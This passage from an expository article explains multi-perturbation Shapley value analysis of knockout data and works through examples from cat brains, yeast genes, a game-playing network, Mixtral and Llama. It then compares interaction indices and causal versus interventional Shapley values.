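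According to *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, Shapley's own theorem covered only superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions earn at least as much together as the sum of what they earn apart. The two hooks fail this condition because each scores 1 alone and they score only 1 together. Researchers use the Shapley value in knockout studies largely because components can back each other up, so this gap would matter. The same paper closes it with a simpler proof that holds for all games.

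The fourth axiom concerns sums of different games, but an investigator usually has only one system. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, shows that the axioms still determine the Shapley value when applied only to games built by adding and subtracting subgames of the original game. In a knockout study, a subgame is the same system with some of its parts permanently disabled.

Serrano credits H. Peyton Young with another way to derive the formula. In 1985 Young replaced the fourth axiom and the one about parts that change nothing with the requirement that a player receive the same share in any two games where the player's marginal contributions are the same. Only the Shapley value satisfies this requirement and the axioms about the total and about interchangeable players. Any other division breaks at least one axiom in Shapley's set and one in Young's. Whether that is a fault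 depends on whether the axioms suit the system, so neither theorem proves Fakhar and colleagues' claim that any other division is either incorrect or suboptimal.

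## Estimating Shapley values from multiple knockouts

An exact Shapley value requires the score of every coalition, and few systems are small enough for anyone to measure them all. The network that Fakhar and Hilgetag trained to play Space Invaders has only 19 neurons, but these form 524,288 coalitions. A system with 256 parts has about 10⁷⁷. Multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA) estimates the values from far fewer knockouts.

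### From predicting damage to dividing credit

MSA grew out of functional contribution analysis, an attempt to predict the effects of damage. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) gave each part of a network a number, chosen so that the numbers together predict as well as possible how the network performs after any combination of lesions.

*Who Does What?* (Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, 2000) described a forerunner of the method. To predict the score of a damaged network, the algorithm adds up the contributions of the intact neurons and converts the sum to a score using a curve that never falls as the sum rises. It starts with random contributions and fits the curve to the measured scores. It then adjusts the contributions to reduce the prediction error under that curve, and repeats both steps until the error stops shrinking.

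They tried this on a ten-neuron network that they had deliberately made hard to analyze, including by adding neurons that back each other up. Single knockouts did not reveal the backups, but the algorithm found them after training on 64 of the 1,024 possible lesion combinations. Its predicted scores for a test set of 230 combinations had a correlation of 0.998 with the actual scores.

However, different sets of contributions can predict the scores equally well. The exit sign, for example, lights up if its lamp and at least one of its two power supplies work. Contributions of 0.5 for the lamp and 0.25 for each supply predict every score correctly if the curve rises from 0 to 1 between 0.5 and 0.75. Contributions of 0.9 for the lamp and 0.05 for each supply also predict every score correctly if the curve rises between 0.9 and 0.95, so the measurements give no reason to prefer either set.

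In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004), Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues replaced the fitted numbers with the Shapley value and named the new method MSA. Kaufman and colleagues consider this the main advance, because the axioms allow only one set of contributions for a given table of scores. For the exit sign, the contributions are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. MSA still uses prediction, but only to fill in unmeasured scores.

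The first versions of MSA needed a measured or predicted score for every coalition, which limited them to small systems. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) introduced variants without this limit and applied them to neural controllers with up to 100 elements in simulated food-seeking agents.

### Sampling the orders

The variant for large systems relies on the fact that the Shapley value is an average over orders. A pollster can estimate the average of a population from a random sample of people, and an investigator can likewise estimate a Shapley value from a random sample of orders:

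1. Draw a random order of all the parts.
2. Knock out every part and record the score.
3. Restore the parts one at a time in the chosen order, and record the score after each.
4. Credit each part with the change in the score when it came back.
5. Repeat with new random orders, then average the changes for each part.

Starting with the intact system and knocking parts out in the reverse order produces the same scores. The method requires only the score of each coalition along the way, and these scores can come from different animals, so it works even though removed brain tissue can't be restored.

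For the 19-neuron network, each order passes through 20 coalitions. The first (no neurons work) and the last (all neurons work) are the same for every order. A thousand orders therefore need at most 18,002 different scores, less than 4% of the full table, and fewer if some orders share other coalitions.

Suppose an investigator samples the orders BCA, ACB and CAB for the exit sign, where A is the lamp and B and C are the supplies. Adding the lamp turns the sign on in the first and third orders, and adding supply C turns it on in the second. The estimates are therefore 2/3 for the lamp, 0 for B and 1/3 for C. The lamp's estimate happens to be exactly right, but the true shares of B and C are both 1/6. The estimates add up to 1 for any sample of orders, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual shares are accurate.

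### How many orders are enough

The usual measure of sampling error is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value:

standard error = s / √m

Here m is the number of sampled orders and s is the standard deviation of the part's change across orders. In the exit sign, a supply adds 1 in one sixth of the orders and 0 in the rest, so s is √(1/6 × 5/6), or about 0.37. With 100 orders the standard error is 0.037, and with 1,000 it is 0.012. After 1,000 orders, the estimate for a supply would usually fall within 0.024 of its true share of 0.167. Halving the standard error takes four times as many orders.

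The number of parts does not appear in this formula, but the typical share shrinks as the number of parts grows, so the same error can hide a part's share in a larger system. Consider 256 lamps wired so that the string lights up only if all of them work. In any order, the last lamp to return gets all the credit. In 1,000 orders, each lamp comes last about four times on average, and the estimate of its true share, 0.0039, has a standard error of 0.0020. We should expect about five lamps never to come last, and their estimated shares would be zero even though the string cannot light up without them.

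Scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the knockouts. The Space Invaders network averages 337 points, but in one recorded game it scored 670 with all its parts intact. Averaging over many orders reduces this noise too, as long as the scores come from new games instead of being reused.

Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders and found that larger samples gave consistent values, though they warn that other systems may need more. They also estimated the error directly by bootstrapping. They drew 10,000 new samples from the recorded changes and measured how much the average varied between samples.

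When a model runs quickly, the number of knockouts is hardly an obstacle. Fakhar and colleagues used about 7 billion combinations of virtual lesions to estimate how strongly each region influences every other region in computer models of the brain.

### Filling in combinations that nobody tested

Investigators who work with animals or cells usually can't make every combination of knockouts that the random orders require, because some combinations kill the organism and others would take too long to make. In such cases, MSA fits a statistical model, called a predictor, to the tested combinations and uses it to estimate the scores of the rest. It then applies the Shapley formula to measured and predicted scores alike.

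Kaufman and colleagues estimated Shapley values for five yeast genes that help cells copy their DNA after ultraviolet damage. They scored each combination of knockouts by the proportion of cells that survived the radiation, relative to normal yeast. They had results for 21 of the 32 possible combinations and predicted the other 11. *RAD18* and *REV3* received the largest shares, and *CTF18* received only 4%.

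They checked the predictor by leaving out one tested combination at a time, training it on the others and comparing its prediction for the omitted combination with the measured score. The predictions accounted for about 80% of the variation in the yeast scores and between 65% and 80% for the worms with destroyed sensory neurons, depending on the chemical.

They argue that the resulting shares are more accurate than the individual predictions. Each share averages over many predicted scores, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. This holds only if the predictor is unbiased, meaning its predictions aren't consistently too high or too low.

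Bias is a serious risk when the untested combinations differ from the tested ones, as they often do. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that biologists can seldom perturb many elements at once, so the predictor may be trained on light damage and then have to extrapolate to heavy damage. Leaving out one tested combination at a time can't reveal this bias, because none of the combinations left out has the heavy damage that the data lack.

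The two-part systems show how bad this can get. Suppose someone has tested only the intact system and the two single knockouts, and uses the simplest predictor, which assumes that the effects of knockouts add up. For the picture on two hooks, all three measured scores are 1, so the predicted score with both hooks removed is also 1, meaning that the picture stays on the wall. Each hook then gets a share of 0. For the torch, removing either battery lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the predicted score with both removed is −1. Each battery gets a share of 1, and the shares add up to 2.

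If a predictor only adds up the separate effects of single knockouts, the Shapley values calculated from its predictions will always equal the single-knockout deficits, however many coalitions it fills in. This is because single-knockout data contain no information about backups and dependencies. The calculation will still produce what looks like a full set of Shapley values.

A more flexible predictor helps only if the tested combinations are informative enough to train it. In the ten-neuron network, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin trained their algorithm on a mixture of light damage, where each neuron had at most a 20% chance of a lesion, and very heavy damage, where the chance was above 90%. They expected systems with more backups and more complicated interactions to need larger training sets with different degrees of damage. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach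 for lesion symptom mapping*, which applies the predictor variant to stroke patients, notes that MSA has no standard predictor and that the choice may affect the results.

### Lampreys and cats

Keinan and colleagues first tried MSA on a computer model of the circuit that controls swimming in the lamprey, an eel-like fish, and on data from experiments in which other researchers had cooled parts of cats' brains. A model circuit is a convenient test because the investigator can make any combination of lesions and knows how the neurons connect. Cooling doesn't allow as many combinations as a model, but it allows more than surgery. A cooled region stops working only until it warms up, so researchers can test several combinations in the same animal.

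*Causal functional contributions and interactions in the attention network of the brain* (Zavaglia and Hilgetag, 2016) later applied MSA to cooling and lesion experiments on how cats turn towards things they see. The analysis covered the left and right posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, and the left and right superior colliculus. Deactivating the posterior parietal cortex or the superior colliculus on one side makes a cat neglect the opposite half of its visual field, and also deactivating a region on the other side can reverse the deficit, as in Sprague's experiments.

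For turning to the left, the two regions on the right had the largest positive shares and those on the left had negative shares. The left-hand regions therefore tend to hinder left turns, and silencing them can undo the effect of damage on the right or even improve normal performance. An analysis of single knockouts that counted only losses in performance would not have revealed this role.

Four regions have just 16 coalitions, but some of the scores were still missing, so Zavaglia and Hilgetag tested how much the shares depended on particular scores and predictions. Gradual changes in the data made little difference to the shares, but categorical changes did affect them. The weights in the Shapley formula show why. If the score with only one region knocked out is wrong by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, that region's share shifts by a quarter of the error, or 0.025, and each of the other three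 shares shifts by 0.008. If the predictor mistakes complete failure for full performance, the shifts are ten times as large, at 0.25 and 0.083, which in a system this small can change the ranking of the regions.

### Neurons in a game-playing network

In an artificial network, investigators can measure any coalition on demand, so they do not need a predictor. Fakhar and Hilgetag used this ability to compare MSA with single knockouts on the same 19 neurons.

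Both methods found that many neurons contribute almost nothing, but their results differed for some of the most important ones. Silencing neuron 0 alone barely changed the score, yet that neuron had the largest Shapley value in the network. Two other neurons seemed to reduce the score, because it rose when either was silenced. MSA instead gave a large negative Shapley value to a third neuron, even though removing that neuron alone had not raised the score.

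Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single knockouts gave a biased picture. That is fair if the aim is to rank neurons by their average contribution across coalitions. But the small deficit of neuron 0 was accurate, since removing only that neuron from the intact network would lose almost no points. Its Shapley value is high because of what it does when other neurons are missing too. The deficit would be more useful to an engineer deciding which single neuron to delete.

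### Thousands of image filters

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, extended the approach to much larger networks. Their main example was Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, units that each respond to a certain pattern wherever it appears in an image. They silenced a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images. Silencing all the filters one by one in a single order would require more than 17,000 tests of the damaged network, so they looked for tests to skip.

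They reduced the computation by nearly a factor of ten by stopping early. They began with the intact network and removed filters in a random order. Once accuracy fell below a threshold, they counted all later changes in accuracy in that order as zero. The estimates therefore depend mostly on coalitions in which much of the network still works.

Stopping early can itself introduce bias if removing another part would restore the system's function. In the office with the noisy fan, removing the silencer first ruins the call. An investigator who stopped there would miss that removing the fan next restores it, and would give the fan a share of 0 instead of −0.5. Multiple knockouts are meant to detect such effects, though they may be rare in an image classifier that has already lost many of its filters.

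The other way to reduce computation uses a method that statisticians developed for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines with unknown payouts to try again. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to find the 100 filters with the highest Shapley values, and did not need precise values for the rest. After each round of sampling, they calculated a range of plausible values for every filter. They stopped sampling a filter if its whole range lay clearly above or below the current 100th-highest value, and continued sampling the others. On a smaller network, ordinary sampling took around 100,000 samples per filter, while this method took fewer than 10,000 for most filters and gave nearly the same ranking.

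As a test of the ranking, removing the ten top-ranked filters from Inception-v3 together reduced its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty reduced it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters had no effect. The ranking therefore identified a tiny group of filters on which the network depends heavily. The comparison with random filters does not by itself show that single knockouts would have missed this group, because removing an essential filter alone also tends to cause a large deficit.

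The outcome score can be anything measurable, so Ghorbani and Zou also used the method to look for the sources of faults. One face-analysis model made biased predictions against Black women. They identified a few filters responsible for the bias, and silencing those filters reduced it with little loss of overall accuracy and no retraining.

### Experts in a language model

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applied MSA to language models. Co-author Konrad Kording had previously shown, in his microprocessor experiment, how little a complete set of single knockouts can explain.

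Their version of MSA gives each unit a separate share in each of the network's outputs, instead of one share in an overall score. A network that recognises handwritten digits, for example, can have ten outputs, one for each digit, so each unit gets ten shares. This requires no additional knockouts, because each run of the damaged network produces all ten outputs.

Dixit and colleagues compared digit classifiers trained with and without regularization, which discourages needlessly complicated solutions, often by penalising large connection weights. Regularization concentrated the contributions in a few units. Training can therefore change how contributions are distributed among a network's units even when the task is the same, so a share measured in one network may not apply to another.

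They also analysed Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that Mistral AI released in 2023. Each of its 32 layers contains eight sub-networks called experts and selects two of them to process each piece of text. Treating every expert as a part gives 256 parts, so 1,000 orders require about 255,000 scores. At three seconds per score, the whole analysis would take almost nine days.

Knocking out each expert once takes only 257 scores, including one for the intact model, or about thirteen minutes at the same speed. Estimating Shapley values would take days longer, but would provide information about what the experts do when others are missing.

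That information matters when shrinking a model by deleting many units at once, which is one of the uses Dixit and colleagues propose for MSA. Units with low shares may not be safe to delete together, so the smaller model still needs to be tested. In the exit sign, the two power supplies have the lowest shares, but deleting both leaves the sign as dark as deleting the lamp does.

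## Measuring interactions between components

The torch's batteries and the picture's hooks all have a Shapley value of 1/2, although removing one battery puts out the light and removing one hook does nothing. To tell these systems apart, an investigator has to measure how much the effect of one part depends on the other. For two parts, the interaction term measures this:

interaction of A and B = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

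The interaction between components A and B is what A adds when B is working, minus what A adds when B is knocked out. Swapping A and B gives the same number.

| System | Share of A | Share of B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive pair (pumps) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Series pair (batteries) | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Backup pair (hooks) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Brake pair (silencer A, fan B) | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

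Interactions with the same sign can reflect different relationships between components, so the usual reading of positive as synergy and negative as redundancy can mislead. The batteries and the brake pair both have an interaction of +1, and only the fan's negative share shows that one part is doing harm. Negative interactions can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a lamp stands in a window with a closed shutter, and the score is 1 if someone in the street can see the light. The lamp scores 1 without the shutter, and every other combination scores 0. The interaction is −1, the same as for the hooks, although the shutter blocks the lamp's light rather than serving as a backup for it.

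Kaufman and colleagues found this type of interaction between ASH, the pair of worm neurons with a negative share, and ASE, the pair that contributed most to finding each of four attractive chemicals. The interaction was negative for three of the chemicals, meaning each pair contributed less when the other was intact. The researchers took this as a sign that the two pairs suppress each other, and predicted that ASE would work against the worm's avoidance of harmful chemicals.

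In a two-part system, v(none), the two shares and the interaction term determine every score in the table. A part adds its share minus half the interaction if it comes first, and its share plus half the interaction if it comes second. The fan therefore adds −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 if it comes first and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 if it comes second, as before.

### Pairs in larger systems

In a larger system, the interaction between two parts can depend on which other parts are working. The exit sign's power supplies, for example, back each other up only if the lamp works. Keinan and colleagues therefore defined the interaction using three Shapley values, which average over the states of the other parts:

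interaction of i and j = joint value of i and j − value of i with j removed − value of j with i removed

To find the joint value, the investigator treats i and j as a single part, so they always return together. For each of the other two values, the investigator leaves one of the parts out permanently.

If we join the sign's two supplies into one part, it forms a series pair with the lamp, so the supplies' joint value is 1/2. If we instead remove either supply, the other forms a series pair with the lamp and gets 1/2. The interaction between the supplies is therefore 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2. The lamp and the mains have a joint value of 1, because together they light the sign with or without the battery. The lamp is worth 1/2 without the mains, and the mains is worth 0 without the lamp, so their interaction is 1 − 1/2 − 0 = +1/2.

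Game theorists have a similar measure, the Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives its formula for pairs:

interaction of i and j = the sum, over all coalitions S without i and j, of w(S) × [v(S plus i and j) − v(S plus i) − v(S plus j) + v(S)]

w(S) = s! × (n − s − 2)! / (n − 1)!

For pairs, this index is the same as Keinan and colleagues' measure. Each of their three Shapley values is calculated for a system of n − 1 parts, so all three use the same weights, and subtracting them leaves the expression in square brackets. The index is more general only in that it also covers sets of three or more parts.

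The shares and these interactions do not generally add up to the outcome. The exit sign's three shares add up to 1 and its three interactions add up to 1/2, for a total of 1½, but the sign scores only 1. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that the Shapley interaction index, when it covers more than single parts, no longer satisfies the axiom that the values must add up to the total.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) proposes an alternative that keeps this axiom. When the index covers single parts and pairs, each part gets only what it adds by itself, v(i) − v(none). For a pair, the investigator goes through every possible order of the parts and, for each order, calculates the expression in square brackets with only the parts that come before both members working. The pair's index is the average of these values.

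| Exit sign | Shapley values and interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 2/3 | 0 |
| Mains | 1/6 | 0 |
| Battery | 1/6 | 0 |
| Lamp and mains | +1/2 | +2/3 |
| Lamp and battery | +1/2 | +2/3 |
| Mains and battery | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| Sum | 1½ | 1 |

The Shapley-Taylor entries add up to the total being attributed, but the entries for single parts are no longer Shapley values. For example, a lamp's own entry is 0 because it gives no light without power.

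The two indices also weight coalitions differently. In a ten-part system, the Shapley interaction index gives a weight of 1/9 to the case where all eight other parts work. The Shapley-Taylor index gives that case only 1/45 under the formula in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), so it is a poor choice for testing whether two parts back each other up in an almost intact system.

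### Why removing neuron 0 did no harm

Fakhar and Hilgetag used the interaction term to explain an odd result in their Space Invaders network. In the game, the player controls a cannon at the bottom of the screen, shooting at descending aliens and dodging their fire.

Fakhar and Hilgetag used an evolutionary algorithm to generate the network's wiring. It started with 12 input neurons and six output neurons connected at random. In each generation, it tested 128 networks, then recombined and mutated the best ones, sometimes adding or removing neurons and connections. They ran the algorithm 32 times and kept the network with the highest score, which had 19 neurons and 51 working connections.

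The input neurons, which are labeled with negative numbers such as −4, received a compressed version of two frames of the game, because a single frame does not show which way a shot is moving. Each output neuron stood for one of six actions. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. It scored 175 when its input was random noise and 129 when its connection weights were shuffled, so it had learned something about the game.

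Fakhar and Hilgetag cut a connection by stopping it from passing on any signal, and silenced a neuron by cutting all its connections. They kept the remaining weights fixed, so the network could not relearn. They tested each single knockout in 512 trials of 16 games each. For the Shapley values, they sampled 1,000 orders of the neurons and 1,000 orders of the connections, which required about 70,000 different combinations of knockouts.

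Silencing neuron 0 barely changed the score, but cutting one of its 11 connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than any other single knockout. Since cutting all 11 connections did no harm, at least one of the other ten must do harm when the loop is missing.

The Shapley values of the connections suggested which one it was. The loop had a high positive value, and the connection from input neuron −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative value, although cutting that connection alone changed little. Fakhar and Hilgetag then calculated the interaction term for every pair of connections, and these two had the largest positive interaction.

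Recordings of the neurons' activity showed why. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action", and neuron −4 excites it strongly. The inhibitory loop keeps neuron 0 quiet, so the network can choose other actions. Neuron 4, the output for one of the network's most frequent actions, depends on input neuron −1. When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut the loop, nothing restrained neuron 0. Neuron −4 tends to be active when neuron −1 is not, so whenever the input to neuron 4 faded, the network chose "no action". This happened far too often, and the network's score collapsed.

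Also cutting the connection from neuron −4 restored play, because neuron 0 no longer received the input that made it overactive. This is a paradoxical lesion effect. The two connections form a brake pair, in which the loop suppresses the activity that the input from neuron −4 drives. Silencing neuron 0 does no harm because it cuts both connections at once.

This mechanism explains the values of the connections better than those of the neurons. Silencing neuron 0 always cuts both its loop and the input from neuron −4, so no combination of silenced neurons leaves that input in place without the loop. The loop's restraint of the input therefore cannot explain neuron 0's high Shapley value in the analysis of whole neurons, although Fakhar and Hilgetag also attribute that value to the loop.

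Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single knockout changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. The knockouts that changed the correlations most also tended to lower the score most, but the Shapley values showed no such relationship. Fakhar and Hilgetag warn that this agreement gives false confidence in the ranking from single knockouts. Both measures came from the same knockouts, so they were not independent, and neither could reveal an effect that appears only when two connections are missing.

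The second lesion that restored sight in Sprague's cats may have worked in a similar way, by ending one brain region's suppression of another. The network shows that such competition can produce a paradoxical lesion effect without relearning or any other change in the surviving parts, but not that this happened in the cats. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that the network's wiring was inefficient, because evolution added a loop to cancel a harmful input instead of removing the input.

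They also looked for other paradoxical effects among the connections. They counted a pair if one connection had a negative Shapley value when the other was removed and a positive value when the other was intact. The office fan would narrowly fail this strict test, because a silenced fan is harmless but not helpful. They found several such pairs, mostly among those with positive interactions.

The number of paradoxical pairs is much less certain than the mechanism of the main pair, which the recordings show. To save computing time, Fakhar and Hilgetag used 100 orders for the pairs instead of 1,000, which makes the standard error about three times as large. To compensate, they considered only interactions more than two standard deviations from the mean. They acknowledge that this threshold was arbitrary and directly affects how many paradoxical effects they found. The 51 connections form 1,275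 pairs, and if the interaction terms were just normally distributed noise, about 58 would still pass the threshold.

### Interactions among three or more parts

Interactions can also involve more than two parts. The proof that only one rule satisfies Shapley's axioms already used terms for these larger sets, such as the −1 that prevents counting the exit sign's light twice when both supplies work.

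Kaufman and colleagues used the same kind of terms to describe how their five yeast genes work together after ultraviolet damage. The genes produce 32 terms, but Kaufman and colleagues kept only the largest, which gave a formula short enough to read:

survival = *RAD18* × (0.26 *REV3* + 0.17 *RAD24* + 0.12 *ELG1* + 0.20 *REV3* × *RAD24* + 0.15 *REV3* × *ELG1* + 0.10 *RAD24* × *ELG1*)

Each gene's name stands for 1 if the gene is intact and 0 if it is missing. Predicted survival is zero without *RAD18* but 0.17 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.39 without *REV3*. *REV3* encodes an enzyme that copies damaged DNA, so Kaufman and colleagues inferred that yeast probably has another enzyme that can do this, which they would not have inferred from the Shapley values alone.

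Calculating every term soon becomes impossible as systems grow. A group of 96 parts has 4,560 pairs, 142,880 triples and about 61 million sets of five. Recent methods therefore search for the few large terms without calculating the rest. Researchers developed most of these methods to study which words in a text affect a language model's output. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) describes masking words as a form of ablation, and the same mathematics applies to a network's components.

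*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the words "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately treat both "never" and "fails" as positive, although masking "never" and leaving "fails" makes the review negative. The SPEX algorithm identifies the double negative as an interaction.

SPEX writes the score as a sum of terms, one for each set of parts. Each part counts as +1 when it is working and −1 when it is out, and each term is a fixed number times the product of its members' values. The torch and the picture then become:

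torch = 1/4 + A/4 + B/4 + AB/4

picture = 3/4 + A/4 + B/4 − AB/4

The formulas differ only in the constant and the sign of the pair's term. In this notation, the Shapley value depends only on terms with an odd number of parts, so the batteries and the hooks have the same shares. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) estimates Shapley values more efficiently by fitting only these odd terms.

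SPEX assumes that almost all terms are close to zero. It masks words according to an error-correcting code, so that each large term leaves a recognisable pattern in the results. It can handle about 1,000 words, whereas earlier methods for measuring interactions could handle only about 20. However, it can fail if many interactions matter, and it needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions of up to five words in a text of 100.

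Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs by about a factor of ten. They found that if a set of words had one of the largest interaction terms, then on average more than 80% of the sets made by dropping one word did too. Boosted decision trees, a standard prediction method, learn this pattern well. ProxySPEX trains such trees to predict the model's output from the set of unmasked words, then extracts the interactions from the trees.

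The researchers also tested ProxySPEX on 96 attention heads, units that move information between positions in a text, in three neighbouring layers of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ablated 5,000 random subsets of these heads and scored the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history, which took about two and a half hours. They then used the results to choose which heads to delete. On the remaining 111 questions, the reduced model was more accurate than both a model reduced by a method that ignores interactions and the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, mattered more in the later layers. But the random subsets removed about half of the heads on average, so these interactions were measured in heavily damaged layers and may differ from those in the intact model.

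ProxySPEX works less well when a large interaction does not contain smaller ones. For example, if a staircase light has a switch at each end, flipping either switch always changes the light, but the position of one switch alone gives no information about whether the light is on. In simulations with this kind of interaction among sets of five parts, the trees performed poorly.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also uses decision trees but can correct for their errors. It calculates the interactions in the trees exactly, then estimates the interactions in what the trees failed to predict and adds the two together. Across 54 datasets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and another leading method, and it can handle thousands of parts.

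The correction becomes unreliable for larger sets of parts. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for systems with fewer than 30 parts. In larger systems, the number of tested coalitions should be much greater than nᵏ⁻¹, where k is the size of the largest interactions of interest. A system of 96 attention heads would need many more than 96 coalitions for pairs and many more than 9,216 for triples. In Thies and colleagues' experiments, medium-sized systems met this condition only with more than 10,000 coalitions. The 5,000 coalitions that Butler and colleagues tested are therefore too few to correct the estimates for triples, and may be too few even for pairs.

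## Shapley values when components influence one another

Every method so far takes the coalition score v(S) as given. When one component influences another, fixing the first may also change the second. In defining v(S), the investigator has to decide whether to credit that change to the first component or exclude it. The two choices can lead to different Shapley values.

Researchers have argued about this mostly for models that predict an outcome from several inputs, such as the number of bikes rented on a day from the season and the temperature. The components are the inputs. Inputs in the coalition have their actual values in the case being explained, and the rest are treated as unknown. The coalition's score is the model's average output given the known values, and each input's share is its part of the difference between the output in this case and the overall average.

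### A lever, a valve and three coalition scores

Suppose a lever (X1) sets the position of a valve (X2), and the valve's position alone sets the flow of water (Y). We measure all three so that each averages 0. Today the lever is at 1, so the valve and the flow are at 1 too. A model takes both positions as inputs but uses only the valve's to predict the flow.

The predicted flow is 0 when neither position is known and 1 when the valve's position is known. If only the lever's position is known, the score depends on how the investigator fills in the valve's:

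- **Conditioning on observed values.** The investigator averages the output over all recorded cases in which the lever was at 1. The valve was at 1 in all of them, so v(X1) = 1.
- **Breaking the dependence.** The investigator sets the lever to 1 but draws the valve's position from all recorded cases, whatever the lever was doing in them. The valve averages 0, so v(X1) = 0.
- **Intervening downstream.** The investigator sets the lever to 1 and lets the valve respond, so v(X1) = 1.

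In symbols, the three scores are:

conditioning: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

breaking the dependence: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

intervening downstream: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Here f is the model, E is an average, x_S are the actual values of the inputs in S, and X_rest are the other inputs. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" notation for setting a variable from outside rather than observing its value.

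| Coalition score | v(none) | v(X1) | v(X2) | v(X1X2) | Share of lever | Share of valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Breaking the dependence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Intervening downstream | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Conditioning and intervening agree here, but they give different answers if the arrow between the inputs is reversed, as it is when the lever is replaced by a needle that shows the valve's position. A needle at 1 still means the valve is at 1, so conditioning gives the needle a share of 1/2. Pushing the needle to 1 by hand does not move the valve, so intervening gives the needle 0. Records of the two positions would look the same for a lever and a needle, so choosing between these answers requires knowing which input causes the other to move.

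Another option is to keep the scores obtained by intervening but add each cause before its effects. This allows only the order X1, X2, in which the lever adds 1 and the valve adds nothing more, so the shares are (1, 0).

These divisions measure different things about the same chain. The shares (0, 1) show which input the model's formula uses. The shares (1/2, 1/2) show how much setting each input changes the output, averaged over whether the other input has already been set. The shares (1, 0) show how much each input adds once its causes are known.

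Although the lever and the valve work in series, they have the same scores as the two picture hooks when the investigator sets components to 1, because setting either one is enough to raise the flow. In a knockout study, the investigator instead jams components at 0 and leaves those in the coalition to work. Jamming either the lever or the valve keeps the flow at 0, so the scores match those of the torch. The interaction term is −1 when the investigator sets components to 1 and +1 when the investigator jams them at 0, so its sign can't be interpreted without knowing which method was used.

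### Explaining the model or the world

Much of the argument began with SHAP, a widely used program for explaining predictions with Shapley values. Its designers, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, justified it in terms of conditioning, but the program treated inputs as independent because that was easier to compute. They presented this as an approximation, and other researchers set out to improve it.

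Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is in fact the correct calculation. They distinguish an object's real features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Moving a real lever moves a real valve, but typing a different lever position into the model doesn't change the valve position entered on the next line. To explain the algorithm, one should therefore change some entries and leave the others unchanged. They also show that conditioning can give credit to an input that the algorithm ignores, such as the lever.

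In a test on linear models, an input's true contribution was defined as its weight times its difference from its average. Shapley values computed by breaking the dependence between inputs came closer to this than values computed by conditioning. But this definition counts only an input's direct effect, and the two sides disagree about whether indirect effects should count too, so the test was almost certain to favor breaking the dependence.

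Breaking the dependence also produces cases that can't exist. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give the example of a person in census data who ends up as both "never married" and "husband". A model's output for such a person may mean little, because the training data contained no one like that.

The argument of Janzing and colleagues doesn't carry over easily to the parts of a brain or a neural network, because it relies on the entries not influencing each other inside the algorithm. Neurons do influence each other, and those influences are part of the system under study. An ordinary knockout lets them operate, so the parts that the missing component used to drive respond to its absence. For example, after Sprague removed a cat's visual cortex, the colliculus stopped working.

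### Direct and indirect effects

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) propose setting inputs by intervention, letting the effects pass downstream, and averaging over all orders as usual. They also split each marginal contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the average output when an input takes its actual value while the unknown inputs vary as before. The indirect effect is the further change when the unknown inputs respond. The lever's 1/2 is entirely indirect, and the valve's 1/2 is entirely direct. Breaking the dependence leaves only direct effects, so the lever gets nothing.

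The main example for causal Shapley values is a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., where season affects the weather. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December. The temperature was about 13°C on both days, which is cool for October but warm for December. Shapley values that break the dependence between season and weather gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based almost entirely on temperature. Shapley values that count causes first put most of the emphasis on season. Causal Shapley values credited both season and temperature, and explained the two days differently.

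Heskes and colleagues consider this the most natural explanation and cite psychological theories of how people judge causes, but they acknowledge that nobody had yet tested it on users. They also cite a theory that people mainly credit the root cause when events follow one another, which would favour giving the lever all the credit.

### Causes before effects

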